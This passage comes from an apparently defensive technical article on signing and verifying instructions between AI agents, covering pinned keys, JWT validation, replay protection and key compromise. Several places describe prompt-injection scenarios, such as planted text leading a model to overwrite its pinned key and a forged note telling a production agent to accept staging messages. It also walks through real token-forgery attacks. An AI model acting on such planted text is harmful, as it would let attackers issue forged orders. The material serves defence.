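The company can build the pinned key into the agent's image, the packaged copy of the program and its files from which the platform starts each agent. Any check the company makes on the image then covers the key too. But a new key requires a new image, and if staging and production have separate control planes, each needs its own image.

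The key can also go into a configuration file that the company's deployment tools copy to every machine. Varghese's design, which is for agents on several machines, puts a `public_key` line for each agent in the file that lists them. Every machine already needs that file, so the keys require no further infrastructure.

With enrolment, the agent receives the key when it first registers with the control plane. A documented example is plexd, which Plexsphere describes as a lightweight program that runs on every machine a company manages, maintains encrypted tunnels and firewall rules, and carries out actions that the control plane requests. The documentation calls it a "node agent", using "agent" in the older sense of a background helper that doesn't involve a language model.

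As Plexsphere's *Registration* explains, an operator first gives the machine a one-time bootstrap token. plexd presents the token to the control plane, which replies with the machine's identity and the control plane's Ed25519 public key, among other things. plexd saves the key to disk, deletes the file that held the token, and loads the saved key whenever it restarts.

The bootstrap token proves the machine's identity to the control plane, but not the reverse. To authenticate the control plane, plexd relies on the TLS connection that delivers the key. If an attacker could impersonate the control plane during enrolment, the machine would pin the attacker's key and then reject every genuine message. plexd still depends on TLS after enrolment, because it also accepts replacement keys from the settings it regularly fetches.

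A pinned public key needs protection against replacement, even though it isn't secret. Plexsphere's *Key Storage* states that only the account running plexd can read or write the key files, and recommends a dedicated account. An AI agent needs a stricter separation. If its language model can call a tool that writes files, and that tool runs under the account that owns the pinned key, text planted in a document could lead the model to overwrite the key. Kasselman and colleagues' rule is that the model should have no access to credentials, and it would make sense to extend this rule to the keys the agent uses to check signatures.

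### How plexd checks an event

The control plane sends plexd its instructions as events over a long-lived web connection. According to Plexsphere's *Event Verification*, the signature on each event covers the event's type, identifier, time of issue, nonce and payload. plexd's code writes these fields in a fixed order instead of using RFC 8785. This works as long as the control plane uses the same order.

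plexd first checks that the signature, nonce and timestamp are present. It rejects an event whose timestamp is more than five minutes old or more than five minutes in the future. Then it verifies the signature, and last of all it checks whether it has seen the nonce before. It records a nonce only after the signature has passed, since otherwise an attacker could fill the record with invented nonces from forged events. Only an event that passes every check reaches the code that acts on it.

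The time limits leave a small gap for replays. plexd keeps a nonce for five minutes. If the control plane's clock is four minutes ahead of the machine's, an event that arrives immediately will have an acceptable timestamp for about nine minutes, but plexd may discard its nonce after little more than five. Between those times, a replayed copy could pass every check. If the two clocks agree, there is no gap.

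The five fields also don't include a recipient, so unless the payload names one, an event meant for one machine would verify at every other machine that pins the same key. plexd receives its events over an encrypted connection, which limits who could exploit either weakness. An agent that collects its messages from a shared queue would lack that protection, which is why the deployment envelope above has a `recipient` field.

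### Who signs the message

plexd has only one sender to deal with. When agents also give each other instructions, there are three ways to arrange the keys:

| Arrangement | Who signs the instruction about build 418 | What the deployment agent pins |
|---|---|---|
| Central signing | The control plane | The control plane's key |
| Signed key list | The planning agent | The control plane's key |
| Directly pinned peers | The planning agent | The planning agent's key, and that of every other agent that may write to it |

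Under central signing, the control plane can check every instruction against policy before signing it. But agents can't instruct each other while the control plane is down. The deployment agent also has to rely solely on the control plane to confirm that the request came from the planning agent, and anyone who steals the control plane's key can sign in any agent's name.

In the Go software package *envelope* (2026), a coordinator signs messages to its AI workers, though with a shared secret. Its developers describe an incident in which a worker rejected a legitimate correction to the scope of its job as prompt injection (an attempt to plant instructions in a model's input), because it assessed the wording before checking the origin. With the package, the worker checks the origin first. The coordinator computes an HMAC over a fixed text of fifteen lines, including the task, the worker's session,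 the expiry time and a hash of the body. The worker does not reject a message for a suspicious-looking body if the HMAC and the other fields are correct, and it never treats text from a repository as a control message, however closely the text resembles one.

Proof of where an instruction came from helps a worker accept genuine orders as well as refuse false ones. The package still has the usual weakness of a shared secret, which a pinned public key would remove.

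With a signed key list, each agent has its own private key. The control plane signs and distributes a list that pairs each agent's name with its public key. When the planning agent's envelope arrives, the deployment agent verifies the list with the pinned control-plane key, finds the planning agent's public key there, and uses it to verify the envelope. The control plane does not handle individual messages, so agents can keep working while it is offline. Adding an agent means signing one more entry, and recipients keep the same pinned key. Someone who steals the control plane's private key could still add false entries.

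Each entry in the list can also be sent separately as a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. In the Rust library *agent-mesh-protocol 0.6.2*, a user's key signs the agent's certificate, and the agent includes this certificate in each envelope. The agent's own signature covers the recipient, a nonce, a sequence number and a hash of the payload. The agent's recipients don't need the list, but they have to know beforehand which users' keys to trust.

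Agents that pin each other's keys directly need no central signer, but administering the keys takes work. If each of a hundred agents may write to all the others, each has to pin 99 keys, and somebody has to add a new agent's key to each recipient before that recipient will accept its messages. That is reasonable for a handful of agents that rarely change.

Varghese combines direct pinning with a form of vouching. The configuration file contains the keys of agents that the company plans in advance. When a supervisor (the program that starts and restarts other agents) creates an agent during operation, it announces the new agent's public key in a signed message. Recipients verify the message with the supervisor's key, which they already have, and then trust the new key.

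### Frameworks that sign envelopes

In Civitas, nobody verified the text naming a message's sender, so any agent could pose as any other. Varghese's design responds to this by making each agent sign the whole envelope, including the sender and recipient, which Velida's sample code left unsigned. The design document is marked "approved", but that doesn't establish that the finished software works this way.

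To catch replays, each recipient stores the last 10,000 nonces. Unless the recipient also enforces a time limit on messages, an attacker can wait until 10,000 newer envelopes have displaced a nonce and then resend the envelope it came from. The design omits signatures between agents in the same process on the grounds that there is no network between them to protect, but one compromised agent could still impersonate the others.

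Varghese warns that signing gives no guarantee between machines unless the connections are authenticated too. This seems too strong when the keys come from the configuration file, because an attacker on the network can't forge a signature without a private key. The attacker could still read, delay or discard messages, so it would be unwise to treat signing as a substitute for TLS.

Envelopes in Fetch.ai's uAgents framework have most of the fields the deployment request needs. According to *src.uagents.envelope*, these include the sender's and target's addresses, a session identifier, the payload, an expiry time, a nonce and a signature. But the expiry time and nonce are optional, and *Agent Envelopes in the Fetch.ai uAgents Framework* describes signatures as something envelopes "can include". A developer could therefore send envelopes with no protection against replay, so the recipient has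 to decide which envelopes to refuse.

In Naylence's *Overlay Security*, the sender signs every envelope and the recipient verifies every one. The sample envelope names a recipient, a time, a message identifier and the signing key. Agents connect through a central node called a sentinel. An agent first presents the sentinel with a token from an OAuth issuer, and the two then exchange public keys. Nobody installs a key beforehand, so the agent's signing key is only as trustworthy as the admission check that precedes the exchange. Someone who steals the credentials an agent uses to obtain its token can presumably connect with their own key pair and sign valid envelopes.

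### Signing and trusting are separate choices

Naylence uses signed envelopes without installing keys in advance, while plexd checks tokens against a pinned key. plexd uses the same pinned key for events and for the session JWTs that people present when they open a secure connection to a machine. The deployment agent's operators could likewise install the token issuer's public key directly, so that the agent never downloads a key set. "Deploy build 418" would still be unprotected, because pinning the key doesn't change what the token's signature covers.

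Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* recommends signing messages to address the gap that TLS leaves at queues. The sending agent should ask AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) to sign each message, and the receiving agent should ask KMS to verify the signature before acting. The signature can travel with the message as an attribute in the queue.

In this design the private key stays in KMS, so an attacker who copies an agent's files does not get it. The recipient has KMS verify each message using a key identifier, instead of pinning a public key. AWS suggests keeping these identifiers in a shared parameter store. A recipient that read the wrong identifier would have KMS verify messages with the wrong key, so permission to edit the store needs as much protection as a pinned key would.

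AWS recommends separate key pairs for each trust zone, a group of agents that share a level of trust, so that one stolen key exposes only one zone. It also promises cryptographic proof of which agent sent a message. Both hold only if each agent has its own key. If all the agents in a zone can sign with the zone's key, a valid signature shows only that one of them sent the message. AWS also describes signing the message's payload, so developers have to put the recipient, time and identifier inside the payload for the signature to cover them.

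AWS recommends adding signatures when messages cross between trust zones, carry sensitive data or pass through intermediaries, or when the recipient needs proof of the individual sender. For agents that connect directly within one trust zone, it considers TLS with OAuth or AWS's own request authentication usually enough. This division is sensible, and under it the planning agent's queued instruction would be signed.

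### Signed Agent Cards in A2A

A2A's own signature format applies to Agent Cards. A card gives the agent's address, and a client reads it before sending anything. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an agent framework, explains that someone who tampers with a card could redirect calls to another host or remove an authentication requirement. The signature stays with the card when a registry passes it on or a client stores it, but it doesn't cover the instruction about build 418, which needs separate protection.

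Signing a card follows the same steps as signing the deployment envelope. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes a JSON Web Signature over a card in RFC 8785 form. The publisher has to sign last, because later changes to the card can invalidate the signature. AG2's software sets some of the card's entries itself, such as whether the agent sends push notifications, and does not start the server if those changes would invalidate the signature on a card the developer supplied. Bernstein, another program that publishes signed cards, leaves the payload out of the signature object, and the verifier rebuilds it from the card it received.

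As in a JWT, the signature's header can identify the key with `kid`. It can also contain `jku`, a web address where the client can download a set of public keys.

A client that trusts any key it finds through `jku` can be tricked in the same way as a recipient that accepts any issuer named in a token. An attacker can copy the deployment agent's card, replace the agent's address with their own, and sign the card with a new key that they publish at their own `jku` address. Jones requires TLS for the download, but TLS only confirms that the key came from the address in the card, and the attacker chose that address.

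The client must decide beforehand which keys or key addresses it accepts. In AG2's software, the developer supplies a function that receives `kid` and `jku` and returns a key. The function in AG2's main example ignores both values and always returns the same public key, which effectively pins the key. A client that deals with many companies could instead keep a list of approved key addresses and refuse any `jku` outside it. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post from the gateway vendor API7, adds that the operator must also choose which algorithms to permit and what happens when a key is revoked. Ghumare points out that even when a signature is correct, the client must still decide whether to delegate work to the organization behind the key.

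According to API7's post, the A2A specification makes signing optional and advises clients to verify signatures when they are present. A client that follows this advice and accepts unsigned cards has little protection against an active attacker, who can delete the signature. Once a developer turns on verification in AG2, the client closes this loophole by refusing to connect to any server whose card is unsigned.

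## What must the recipient check before it acts?

A signature over the recipient, time and task protects the deployment agent only if the agent's code compares those fields with the right values. The table lists the checks for both patterns in order, with the attack each one prevents.

| Step | Per-task token | Signed envelope | Attack if the code skips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the allowed algorithms | Accept only the algorithm configured for this issuer | Use the pinned key's one algorithm | The attacker chooses a weak algorithm, or none |
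| 2. Select the key from trusted configuration | Use `kid` to choose among the issuer's own keys | Use the pinned key | The attacker supplies their own key |
| 3. Verify the signature | Over the header and payload as received | Over the fields in canonical form | Forgery and alteration |
| 4. Check issuer and tenant | Tie `iss` to the key, and read `sub` together with `iss` | Check that this key may sign for this sender | One customer's user poses as another's |
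| 5. Check the recipient | Compare `aud` with the agent's own name | Compare `recipient` with the agent's own name | Redirection to another agent |
| 6. Check the times | `iat` and `exp` | `issued_at` and `expires_at` | Use of an old message or token |
| 7. Reject repeats | `jti`, if each token serves one request | `id` | Replay before expiry |
| 8. Match the task | Compare `task_id` and any permitted parameters with the request | Compare `task` with the work in progress | Permission for one task serves another |
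| 9. Apply permissions | The token's scope and local policy | Local policy for the sender | A genuine agent exceeds its role |

The code has to read `iss` and `kid` before it can verify a token. Until step 3 succeeds, it should use them only to look up entries in its own configuration. The order is otherwise somewhat flexible. For example, plexd rejects stale timestamps before it verifies the signature. But step 7 has to follow step 3, as it does in plexd. The code must finish all nine steps before anything acts on the message.

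Most of the token column follows *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026), a draft revision of RFC 8725. The revision also covers attacks that have become known since the IETF published RFC 8725 in 2020.

### Algorithms, keys and signatures

An attacker can edit a JWT's header, including the algorithm it names. One permitted value is "none", which marks a token as unsigned, and some libraries reported such tokens as valid without checking anything. Some developers banned that exact spelling, but their software ignored capitalization when it chose the algorithm, so it accepted a token marked "noNE" unchecked. Sheffer and colleagues therefore advise developers to list the algorithms they accept instead of the ones they refuse.

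Another attack turns the issuer's public key into a shared secret. Suppose the deployment agent expects RS256, a public-key signature. An attacker writes a token with whatever scope they like, changes the algorithm in the header to HS256, an HMAC, and computes the HMAC using the issuer's published key as the secret. If the agent's library chooses the algorithm from the header, it computes an HMAC with the only key it has, which is that same public key, gets a matching result, and accepts the token. To prevent this, Sheffer and colleagues require developers to use each key with exactly one algorithm and to check this during verification.

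A list of allowed algorithms only helps if the software enforces it. Hacktron's *Advisories* includes a flaw in WSO2's API management products (CVE-2026-5430), which accepted JWTs with algorithms outside the configured set. An attacker could use the flaw to take over administrator accounts. An envelope can avoid this problem by omitting the algorithm field, since the recipient can store the algorithm with the pinned key.

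Selecting the key is also risky, because `kid` comes from a sender the recipient has not yet verified. If the code inserts `kid` directly into a database query, an attacker can include database commands in it. A `jku` address is riskier still, because an attacker can use it to make the deployment agent download from an internal company machine that the attacker cannot reach directly. Sheffer and colleagues recommend a list of approved addresses, the same remedy as for Agent Cards.

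At step 3, the Java library pac4j-jwt treated decryption as verification. A sender can encrypt a JWT with the recipient's public key so that only the recipient can read it, but anyone can use that key, so decrypting the token doesn't show who sent it. According to IlSoftware.it's *JWT Java a rischio*, an attacker could write an unsigned token that claimed administrator rights and encrypt it with the server's public key. The server would decrypt the token, skip the signature check and log the attacker in (CVE-2026-29000).

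Code can also verify one payload and act on another. JSON Web Signature has a JSON format as well as the usual dot-separated one. If a library verifies the JSON version while the application finds the claims by splitting the same text at its dots, an attacker can craft an input that gives each a different payload. A duplicate `build` field in an envelope poses a similar danger. Sheffer and colleagues propose rejecting any JWT that contains characters other than letters, digits, dashes, underscores and periods.

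### Issuers, tenants and kinds of token

A valid signature from an accepted issuer can still lead to the wrong account. Partners that build n8n, a workflow automation platform, into their own products can sign JWTs for their users, and n8n matches each token to a local account. According to The Hacker News' *n8n Token Exchange Flaw Could Let Attackers Log In as Users* (2026), n8n matched on `sub` alone and ignored `iss`. If two partners each had a user numbered 1042, both users reached the same n8n account.

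RFC 7519 allows an issuer to choose `sub` values that are unique only among its own users, so a full identifier needs both `iss` and `sub`. The flaw (CVE-2026-59208) affected only installations that trusted at least two issuers, and The Hacker News found no public exploit code. The public record doesn't show whether an ordinary user at one partner could influence their own `sub`. If they couldn't, deliberate attacks would have been much harder.

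Keys need the same separation. Suppose the deployment agent accepts tokens from its company's issuer and from a partner's, and keeps both sets of public keys in one list. The partner could sign a token that has the company's address in `iss` and the partner's own key in `kid`, and the signature would verify. Sheffer and colleagues require the recipient to check that the key belongs to the issuer named in the token. (The hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 exploited a failure of this kind in 2023.)

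An agent that pins only one control plane's key has little to check at this step. But an agent that serves two customers and pins a key for each must also record which senders each key may sign for. Otherwise, it could accept an order that customer B's control plane signed in the name of customer A's planning agent.

An issuer may also use one key to sign several kinds of token. A token that shows a website that Maria has logged in could have the same issuer and subject as the per-task token for build 418. Sheffer and colleagues recommend giving each kind its own `typ` value in the header and having the recipient check it. RFC 9068, for example, uses `at+jwt` for access tokens. The plain `JWT` in the sample header doesn't distinguish between kinds.

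### The Entra actor tokens

Each customer of Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, has its own directory, called a tenant. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that a missing tenant check let him act as any user in almost any tenant, including a Global Admin, who can change everything in it. He explains how in *One Token to rule them all*.

Some of Microsoft's own services used two nested JWTs to act for users. Before Exchange, the email service, called Azure AD Graph, an older interface to the directory, it obtained a signed "actor token" that identified Exchange and allowed it to impersonate users. Exchange then put the actor token inside a second JWT that named the user and the tenant. This outer token was unsigned by design, with "none" as the algorithm in its header, so anyone who held one actor token could impersonate any user in the tenant for 24 hours.

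Mollema obtained an actor token in his own test tenant and wrote an outer token for a different tenant. He expected the interface to refuse the request, but it returned an error that the user did not exist in that tenant. When he tried the identifier of a real user there, the interface returned the data.

The interface accepted the actor token as valid and looked up the named user, but it did not compare the tenant in the actor token with the tenant in the outer token. It could have done so, because the signed actor token listed its home tenant in both the issuer and audience fields.

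Microsoft assigned the user identifiers in sequence, and Mollema estimates that an attacker could have guessed one in minutes to hours. Guest accounts made the identifiers even easier to get, because a guest's record in one tenant contained that person's identifier from their home tenant.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide three days later. Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's Security Response Center told the news site The Stack that engineers had changed the faulty validation code and that the company was removing the old protocol sooner than planned. According to Microsoft's *Azure Entra Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), customers didn't need to take any action and nobody had exploited the flaw (CVE-2025-55241). Microsoft first rated its severity 9.0 out of 10, then raised the rating to 10.0 on 18 September because it had wrongly marked the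 attack as difficult.

The finding that nobody exploited the vulnerability is based on Microsoft's internal data. According to Mollema, customers had no logs that would show an attacker reading their directories through this interface, although changes usually left a trace.

Microsoft already knew that the general arrangement was dangerous. Six days before the report, *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* (Kannan, 2025) described services that could impersonate users without proof that a user was involved. Kannan, a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, wrote that more than 200 engineers had by then dealt with over 1,000 such cases.

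A developer of an agent system could easily repeat the design by giving the orchestrator a signed service token and putting the user's name in an ordinary web header beside it. The recipient would then have good evidence that the orchestrator was calling, but only the orchestrator's claim that Maria had made the request. The token for build 418 instead carries Maria's name in `sub`, which the issuer signs.

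### The recipient's own name

Under central signing, every agent pins the same control-plane key. With a hundred agents, an envelope meant for one also passes the signature check at the other 99, and only the recipient field shows which agent it is for.

Before acting on a message, an agent must check that the `recipient` field matches its own name. Suppose one control plane serves both staging and production, and it signs "clear the orders table and deploy build 418" for the staging agent, a routine command on a test copy. Two seconds later, an attacker with access to the queue copies the envelope into the production agent's inbox. The signature is valid, the message is fresh, and the production agent hasn't seen the identifier before because the original went to a different agent. If its code doesn't check the recipient, it deletes real customers' orders.

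The comparison works only if the name is unique among all the agents that pin the key. The sample envelope's recipient is `deployment-agent`, which gives no protection if production and the payments team also use that name. A longer name such as `deployment-agent.staging.example.com` would solve this. The agent also has to read its own name from its configuration, so an engineer who sets up production by copying staging's configuration file can defeat the check without noticing.

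Agents that pin each other's keys directly have the same problem on a smaller scale, because an envelope from the planning agent passes the signature check at every agent that pins the planning agent's key.

The equivalent failure for tokens is a missing or overly broad audience. If a token has no `aud` claim, an attacker can present it to any service that accepts its issuer. The attacker may be a legitimate recipient that forwards a token it was sent, which Sheffer and colleagues call a substitution attack. They require an audience whenever an issuer serves, or may later serve, more than one recipient, and the recipient must reject a token whose audience is missing or names only others.

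The `aud` claim can also hold a list, in which case each recipient on the list can use the token at the others. *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization* (Okutomi, 2026), an Internet-Draft, has recipients reject such tokens unless local policy allows that exact list. An audience that covers a whole trust domain, as in Raut's transaction tokens, also lets each recipient use the token at the others. In both cases, a narrow scope limits the damage. The production agent would still refuse a token scoped to `deploy:staging`, but would accept one scoped to `deploy`.

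### Times and the replay store

The time check makes stolen tokens and recorded messages useless after a while. It also limits how many identifiers the recipient must store to recognize a repeat.

Clocks on different machines disagree slightly, so recipients usually allow some tolerance. Suppose messages last 300 seconds and the deployment agent tolerates a difference of 60 seconds in either direction. If the sender's clock is 60 seconds ahead, a message can arrive 60 seconds before its stated time of issue, as the recipient's clock measures it. The recipient goes on accepting copies until 60 seconds after the stated expiry. It must therefore remember the identifier for

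300 + 2 × 60 = 420 seconds

At 200 messages a second, that requires room for up to

200 × 420 = 84,000 identifiers

If the clocks agree and messages arrive without delay, the store holds about 72,000 identifiers. At 16 bytes each, even the full 84,000 take up only about 1.3 megabytes, plus overhead.

A fixed-size nonce store can be too small without anyone noticing. In Varghese's design, each recipient keeps 10,000 nonces, which would last 50 seconds at 200 messages per second. An attacker could then replay a message that was still valid for another four minutes. plexd has a gap because it counts the clock tolerance in only one direction.

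The recipient should also set its own maximum message lifetime and reject anything longer, whatever expiry the sender has signed. If it accepted messages that lasted 24 hours, like Microsoft's actor tokens, it would have to store about 17.3 million identifiers for the same traffic.

Each entry should combine the identifier with the sender or issuer. Otherwise identifiers from two senders might collide by accident, or a malicious sender might use up an identifier that it expects another agent to send.

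### Several copies and honest retries

Companies often run several copies of an agent behind a load balancer, which splits traffic among them. If each copy keeps its own replay store, an attacker can send one recorded deployment request to every copy, and five copies may run the same deployment five times.

A shared store can stop two copies of the recipient from acting on the same request if it checks for an identifier and adds it in a single operation. If these are separate steps, both copies can find no entry and proceed. For requests that must not run twice, Okutomi recommends a strongly consistent store, in which every copy sees an entry as soon as any copy has written it. A company with data centres in several regions can assign each identifier to one region, provided the attacker can't choose the region.

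A restart causes the same problem for an agent that keeps the store in memory, because the agent loses its record of messages that are still valid. The company can write the store to disk, or the agent can refuse every message with an issue time earlier than 60 seconds after the restart. That cutoff covers any message the agent could have accepted before restarting, but genuine senders then have to wait a minute or two.

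Some repeats are legitimate. If the planning agent's connection drops just after it sends the instruction, it can't tell whether the deployment agent received it, so it may send it again. Many queues also redeliver a message when the recipient doesn't acknowledge it in time. The deployment agent can't distinguish these repeats from a replay attack by looking at the bytes, but it can handle both by sending the planning agent the stored result of the first attempt, without carrying out the instruction again.

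To retry after an envelope expires, the planning agent must send a new one with a new `id`, which will not match any entry in the replay store. The envelope therefore also needs an operation identifier, such as "release-2291, step 3", that stays the same across retries. A retry is legitimate when the original sender signs the new envelope and it refers to the same operation. The deployment agent then acts only if that step has not already run.

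Okutomi proposes that recipients record the identifier before notifying the application that a message has passed the checks. If the agent crashes between these steps, someone has to retry the task. If the order were reversed, a crash could make the task run twice.

When the replay store is unavailable, Okutomi allows local policy to make a narrow exception for idempotent requests, meaning those that have the same effect whether they run once or twice. Such a request can still do harm if something changes between the two runs. Installing build 418 twice in a row is idempotent, but installing it again after someone has moved staging to build 419 undoes their work.

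Step 7 is harder with tokens. If each task has one token, the planning agent may need to use it to start the deployment, ask about its progress and perhaps cancel it. A deployment agent that accepted each `jti` only once would refuse the second request. The issuer could sign a separate token for each request, but this would add traffic to the issuer. The sender could instead put a fresh identifier in each request, but the issuer's signature doesn't cover the request, so an attacker could change the identifier and replay the rest. An envelope avoids this problem because each message has its own `id`.

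### Genuine parts in the wrong combination

Suppose Maria has approved two tasks. For release-2291, the planning agent may deploy build 418 to staging. For release-2304, scheduled for next week, it may also erase the staging database. While the deployment agent is working on release-2291, it receives a request to erase the database, with the token for release-2304 attached. The planning agent may have mixed up its tokens, or an attacker may have misled it. The token's signature, issuer, audience and times are all correct, and its scope permits the erasure, but it belongs to a different task from the one the deployment agent is working on.

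Okutomi calls this "context diversion", where a recipient accepts genuine credentials for a different service, tenant, agent, task or target than it intended. The draft defends against this mainly by distinguishing observed values, which come from the message and its credentials, from expected values, which come from the recipient's own policy. In the example, the deployment agent should take the expected task from its own record of the work in progress. If the code copied the expected task from the incoming message, the comparison would always succeed.

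The draft includes a minimum set of cases a recipient must reject. Several involve a session proof, which is a proof of possession tied to one connection.

| What is genuine | Why the recipient must reject it |
|---|---|
| The token and the agent's identity | The request concerns a different target from the expected one |
| The token | The session proof belongs to another TLS connection |
| The session proof on an open connection | The agent reuses its one-time value for a second task |
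| The number of the parent task | The agent has no delegated permission of its own |
| A gateway's identity | The gateway presents it as the identity of the agent behind it |

To let the recipient detect such mismatches, the agent's session proof includes a hash of the audience, task, target, exact token bytes and a random value the recipient has just chosen. Each value comes after its length in the hashed data, so an attacker can't move characters from one field to the next and get the same bytes. The proof also includes a hash of a value that the two ends of a TLS connection can compute from their shared secrets. That value differs on every connection, so an attacker can't reuse the proof on another one.

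This construction requires a direct connection between the two agents. If a gateway ends the TLS session, the deployment agent can't compute the value for the planning agent's connection. Okutomi leaves gateways to a separate specification and lists what that specification would have to define. Agents behind gateways and queues, which most need signed messages, therefore can't use this construction. Okutomi also acknowledges that two programs can't work together from this draft alone, because it doesn't specify the message formats.

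In *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, Bu (2026) proposes that designers document each security statement a protocol relies on. They write down which field carries it, who verifies it and how, what it applies to, what makes it out of date, and what happens when the check fails. Bu warns against letting one statement stand in for another. For example, a session identifier doesn't prove that anyone delegated authority, and an audit log entry doesn't prove that anyone authorized the action.

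Filling in Bu's table would have exposed the gateway attack on build 418. The `sub` field carries the statement "Maria is the user". The deployment agent verifies it through the issuer's signature, and it lapses when the token expires. A token with only a scope has no field for the statement "the build is 418". Both drafts are individual proposals that expire in January 2027, but a team can fill in the table without waiting for a standard.

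Even when everything matches, the deployment agent still has to work out what the sender may do. Okutomi defines the effective permission as an intersection:

effective = granted by the token ∩ allowed by local policy ∩ requested for this task

If the token grants deployment and rollback, and local policy allows deployment and restarting, the agent may deploy when asked. A rollback request would fail because local policy doesn't allow rollbacks. A recipient of plain envelopes has no token to check, so it relies on its own record of what each sender may request.

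### Ordinary code and rejection by default

A language model can't reliably compute Ed25519 signatures on its own. Ordinary code should also handle the simple comparisons among the nine steps, because the attacker writes part of the model's input. For example, a message addressed to the staging agent could include a note saying that the company renamed its agents last night and that the production agent should now accept messages addressed to staging. A model might treat this as true, but code that compares the two names gives the same result with or without the note.

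Models also tend to overlook small differences, such as the one between `deployment-agent-staging` and `deployment_agent_staging`, which might be two agents. This habit is useful in conversation but dangerous when authenticating a message. Okutomi bars recipients from using model interpretation to accept a message, and from correcting aliases, spelling variants and display names at that stage. If a genuine sender has used the wrong form of a name, an engineer should correct it at the source.

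The code must reject a message when a check fails or can't run. Cybernews' *Critical Authlib authentication bypass flaw leaves countless apps in danger* reports a CERT Coordination Center warning about a function in Authlib, a widely used Python library, that breaks this rule. The function reads signed objects that can contain a list of signatures, and it treats an object as valid unless it finds a bad signature. If the list is empty, it therefore accepts unsigned data (CVE-2026-96760).

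Verification code should start from "rejected" and change to "accepted" only after every check has passed. A missing field, an unknown key or an unreachable replay store then leads to rejection without special handling.

Rejection also means keeping the message's text away from the model. Passing a failed message along with a label such as "unverified sender" leaves the decision to the model. An attacker's text can also reach the model through error reports, if the code includes the rejected message in an error and the agent's software adds errors to the model's context. Okutomi advises against repeating the sender's raw values in diagnostics.

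The drawback is that someone who can disable the replay store can also stop all deployments. For most instructions, a delay does less harm than a forged order. An order to stop work is harder, because rejecting a genuine one leaves the agent running. A company might reasonably let its agents obey a signed stop order while the replay store is down, since a replayed copy would only waste some time. The agents would still check the signature and recipient.

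## Whom does each pattern trust, and what if that party is compromised?

The nine checks are reliable only if nobody but the owner can use a private key. An attacker who has the key can forge an order to deploy build 401, the build with the security hole, and the order will pass every cryptographic check. Only the recipient's own permission rules can then stop it. The harm depends on whose key the attacker has and how many agents trust it.

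### What an attacker could forge

The table shows what an attacker could get a recipient to accept after each compromise, if the recipient carries out all nine checks.

| What the attacker controls | Per-task token | Envelope, central signing | Envelope, signed key list | Envelope, directly pinned peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bearer token | Any instruction within its scope, at its audience, until it expires | No such token in use | No such token in use | No such token in use |
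| The planning agent's private key | New tokens for that agent, within the issuer's policy | Requests from that agent, within the control plane's policy | Envelopes from that agent to anyone | Envelopes from that agent to anyone who pins its key |
| The message broker | Altered instructions, within the scope of any token it carries | Nothing, but it can withhold messages | Nothing, but it can withhold messages | Nothing, but it can withhold messages |
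| The issuer's private key | Tokens for any user, agent or task, at every recipient that accepts the issuer | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The control plane's private key | Nothing, unless the control plane is also the issuer | Any instruction from any agent | False keys on the list, then envelopes from any agent | Nothing |
| The recipient's source of public keys | With the issuer's published key set: the same as with the issuer's private key | With the pinned key: any instruction to that agent | With the list: nothing, because a change breaks its signature | With the configuration file: envelopes from any agent, to every agent that reads the file |
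| The deployment agent's image | Any instruction to that agent | Any instruction to that agent | Any instruction to that agent | Any instruction to that agent |

A stolen token does the least harm. Someone who copies the token for release-2291 can order any staging deployment until the token's five-minute lifetime ends. Kasselman and colleagues warn that an attacker might find a token in log files or crash dumps, and advise recipients to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the whole token.

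A thief with the planning agent's private key can pose as that agent but no other. If the thief must request tokens from the issuer or signatures from the control plane, each request leaves a record there and may violate a policy. Under a signed key list or direct pinning, the thief can send messages directly to recipients without going through a central service.

A dishonest broker can withhold a signed envelope even though it can't alter one. Suppose the planning agent signs "deploy build 418 to staging" and, a minute later, "cancel the deployment". If the broker delivers only the first message, the deployment agent sees a valid signature and can't tell that anything is missing. Consecutive numbers inside the signed envelopes would reveal the gap when a later message arrived. A signed acknowledgement would let the planning agent notice sooner. The broker can also read whatever it carries,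 so AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration* calls for both encrypting and signing messages that pass through intermediaries.

Downloading keys means also trusting whoever controls the web address where the issuer publishes its key set. An attacker who takes over that address can add their own public key without needing the issuer's private key. A pinned key avoids this risk. A signed key list mostly does too, but an attacker can deliver an old list whose signature is still valid, which might bring back an agent that the company has removed. The list therefore needs a version number and an expiry time, both covered by the signature.

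No message format helps if an attacker can change the deployment agent's image, because they can delete the checks. Taking over the control plane is worse than stealing its key, because the control plane starts the agents, and an attacker who controls it can start them from altered images whichever pattern the company uses.

### A control plane that signs for everyone

Under central signing, the deployment agent receives an envelope that names `planning-agent` as its sender and carries the control plane's signature. The signature proves that the control plane relayed the instruction under that name, but the planning agent may not have written it. A bug in the control plane, a dishonest administrator, or someone who stole the control plane's key could produce the same envelope.

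This matters most after an incident. Suppose build 401 reaches the live service, and the records contain a signed order from the planning agent, but the agent's own logs don't. Investigators can't use the signature to decide which is right, because the control plane could have created the order itself. An issuer could also create such an order, since it can name any agent in a token.

The planning agent could sign its instruction before submitting it, and the control plane could add its own signature. The deployment agent would then check both, using a signed key list to look up the planning agent's public key. If the control plane also signs that list, it can put a false key there and produce both signatures itself. If one service signs the list and another relays messages, neither can do this alone, as long as different people run them. A company that trusts its control plane completely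 may not need any of this, but it shouldn't then treat the signed messages as evidence of what each agent did.

### Which services have to be running

If every message depends on a central party, that party's failure can also stop all work. The table lists what must be online for each pattern.

| Arrangement | When a task starts | When the recipient verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Per-task JWT | The issuer | Nothing, once the recipient has the issuer's public keys |
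| Opaque token | The issuer | The issuer |
| Central signing | The control plane, and again for every later message | Nothing |
| Signed key list | Nothing, if both agents have a current list | Nothing |
| Directly pinned peers | Nothing | Nothing |

An opaque token is a random string, so the recipient has to ask the issuer what it permits. Kasselman and colleagues' draft allows both kinds. Asking the issuer makes revocation easier, but if the issuer fails, requests are blocked even from agents that already have a token.

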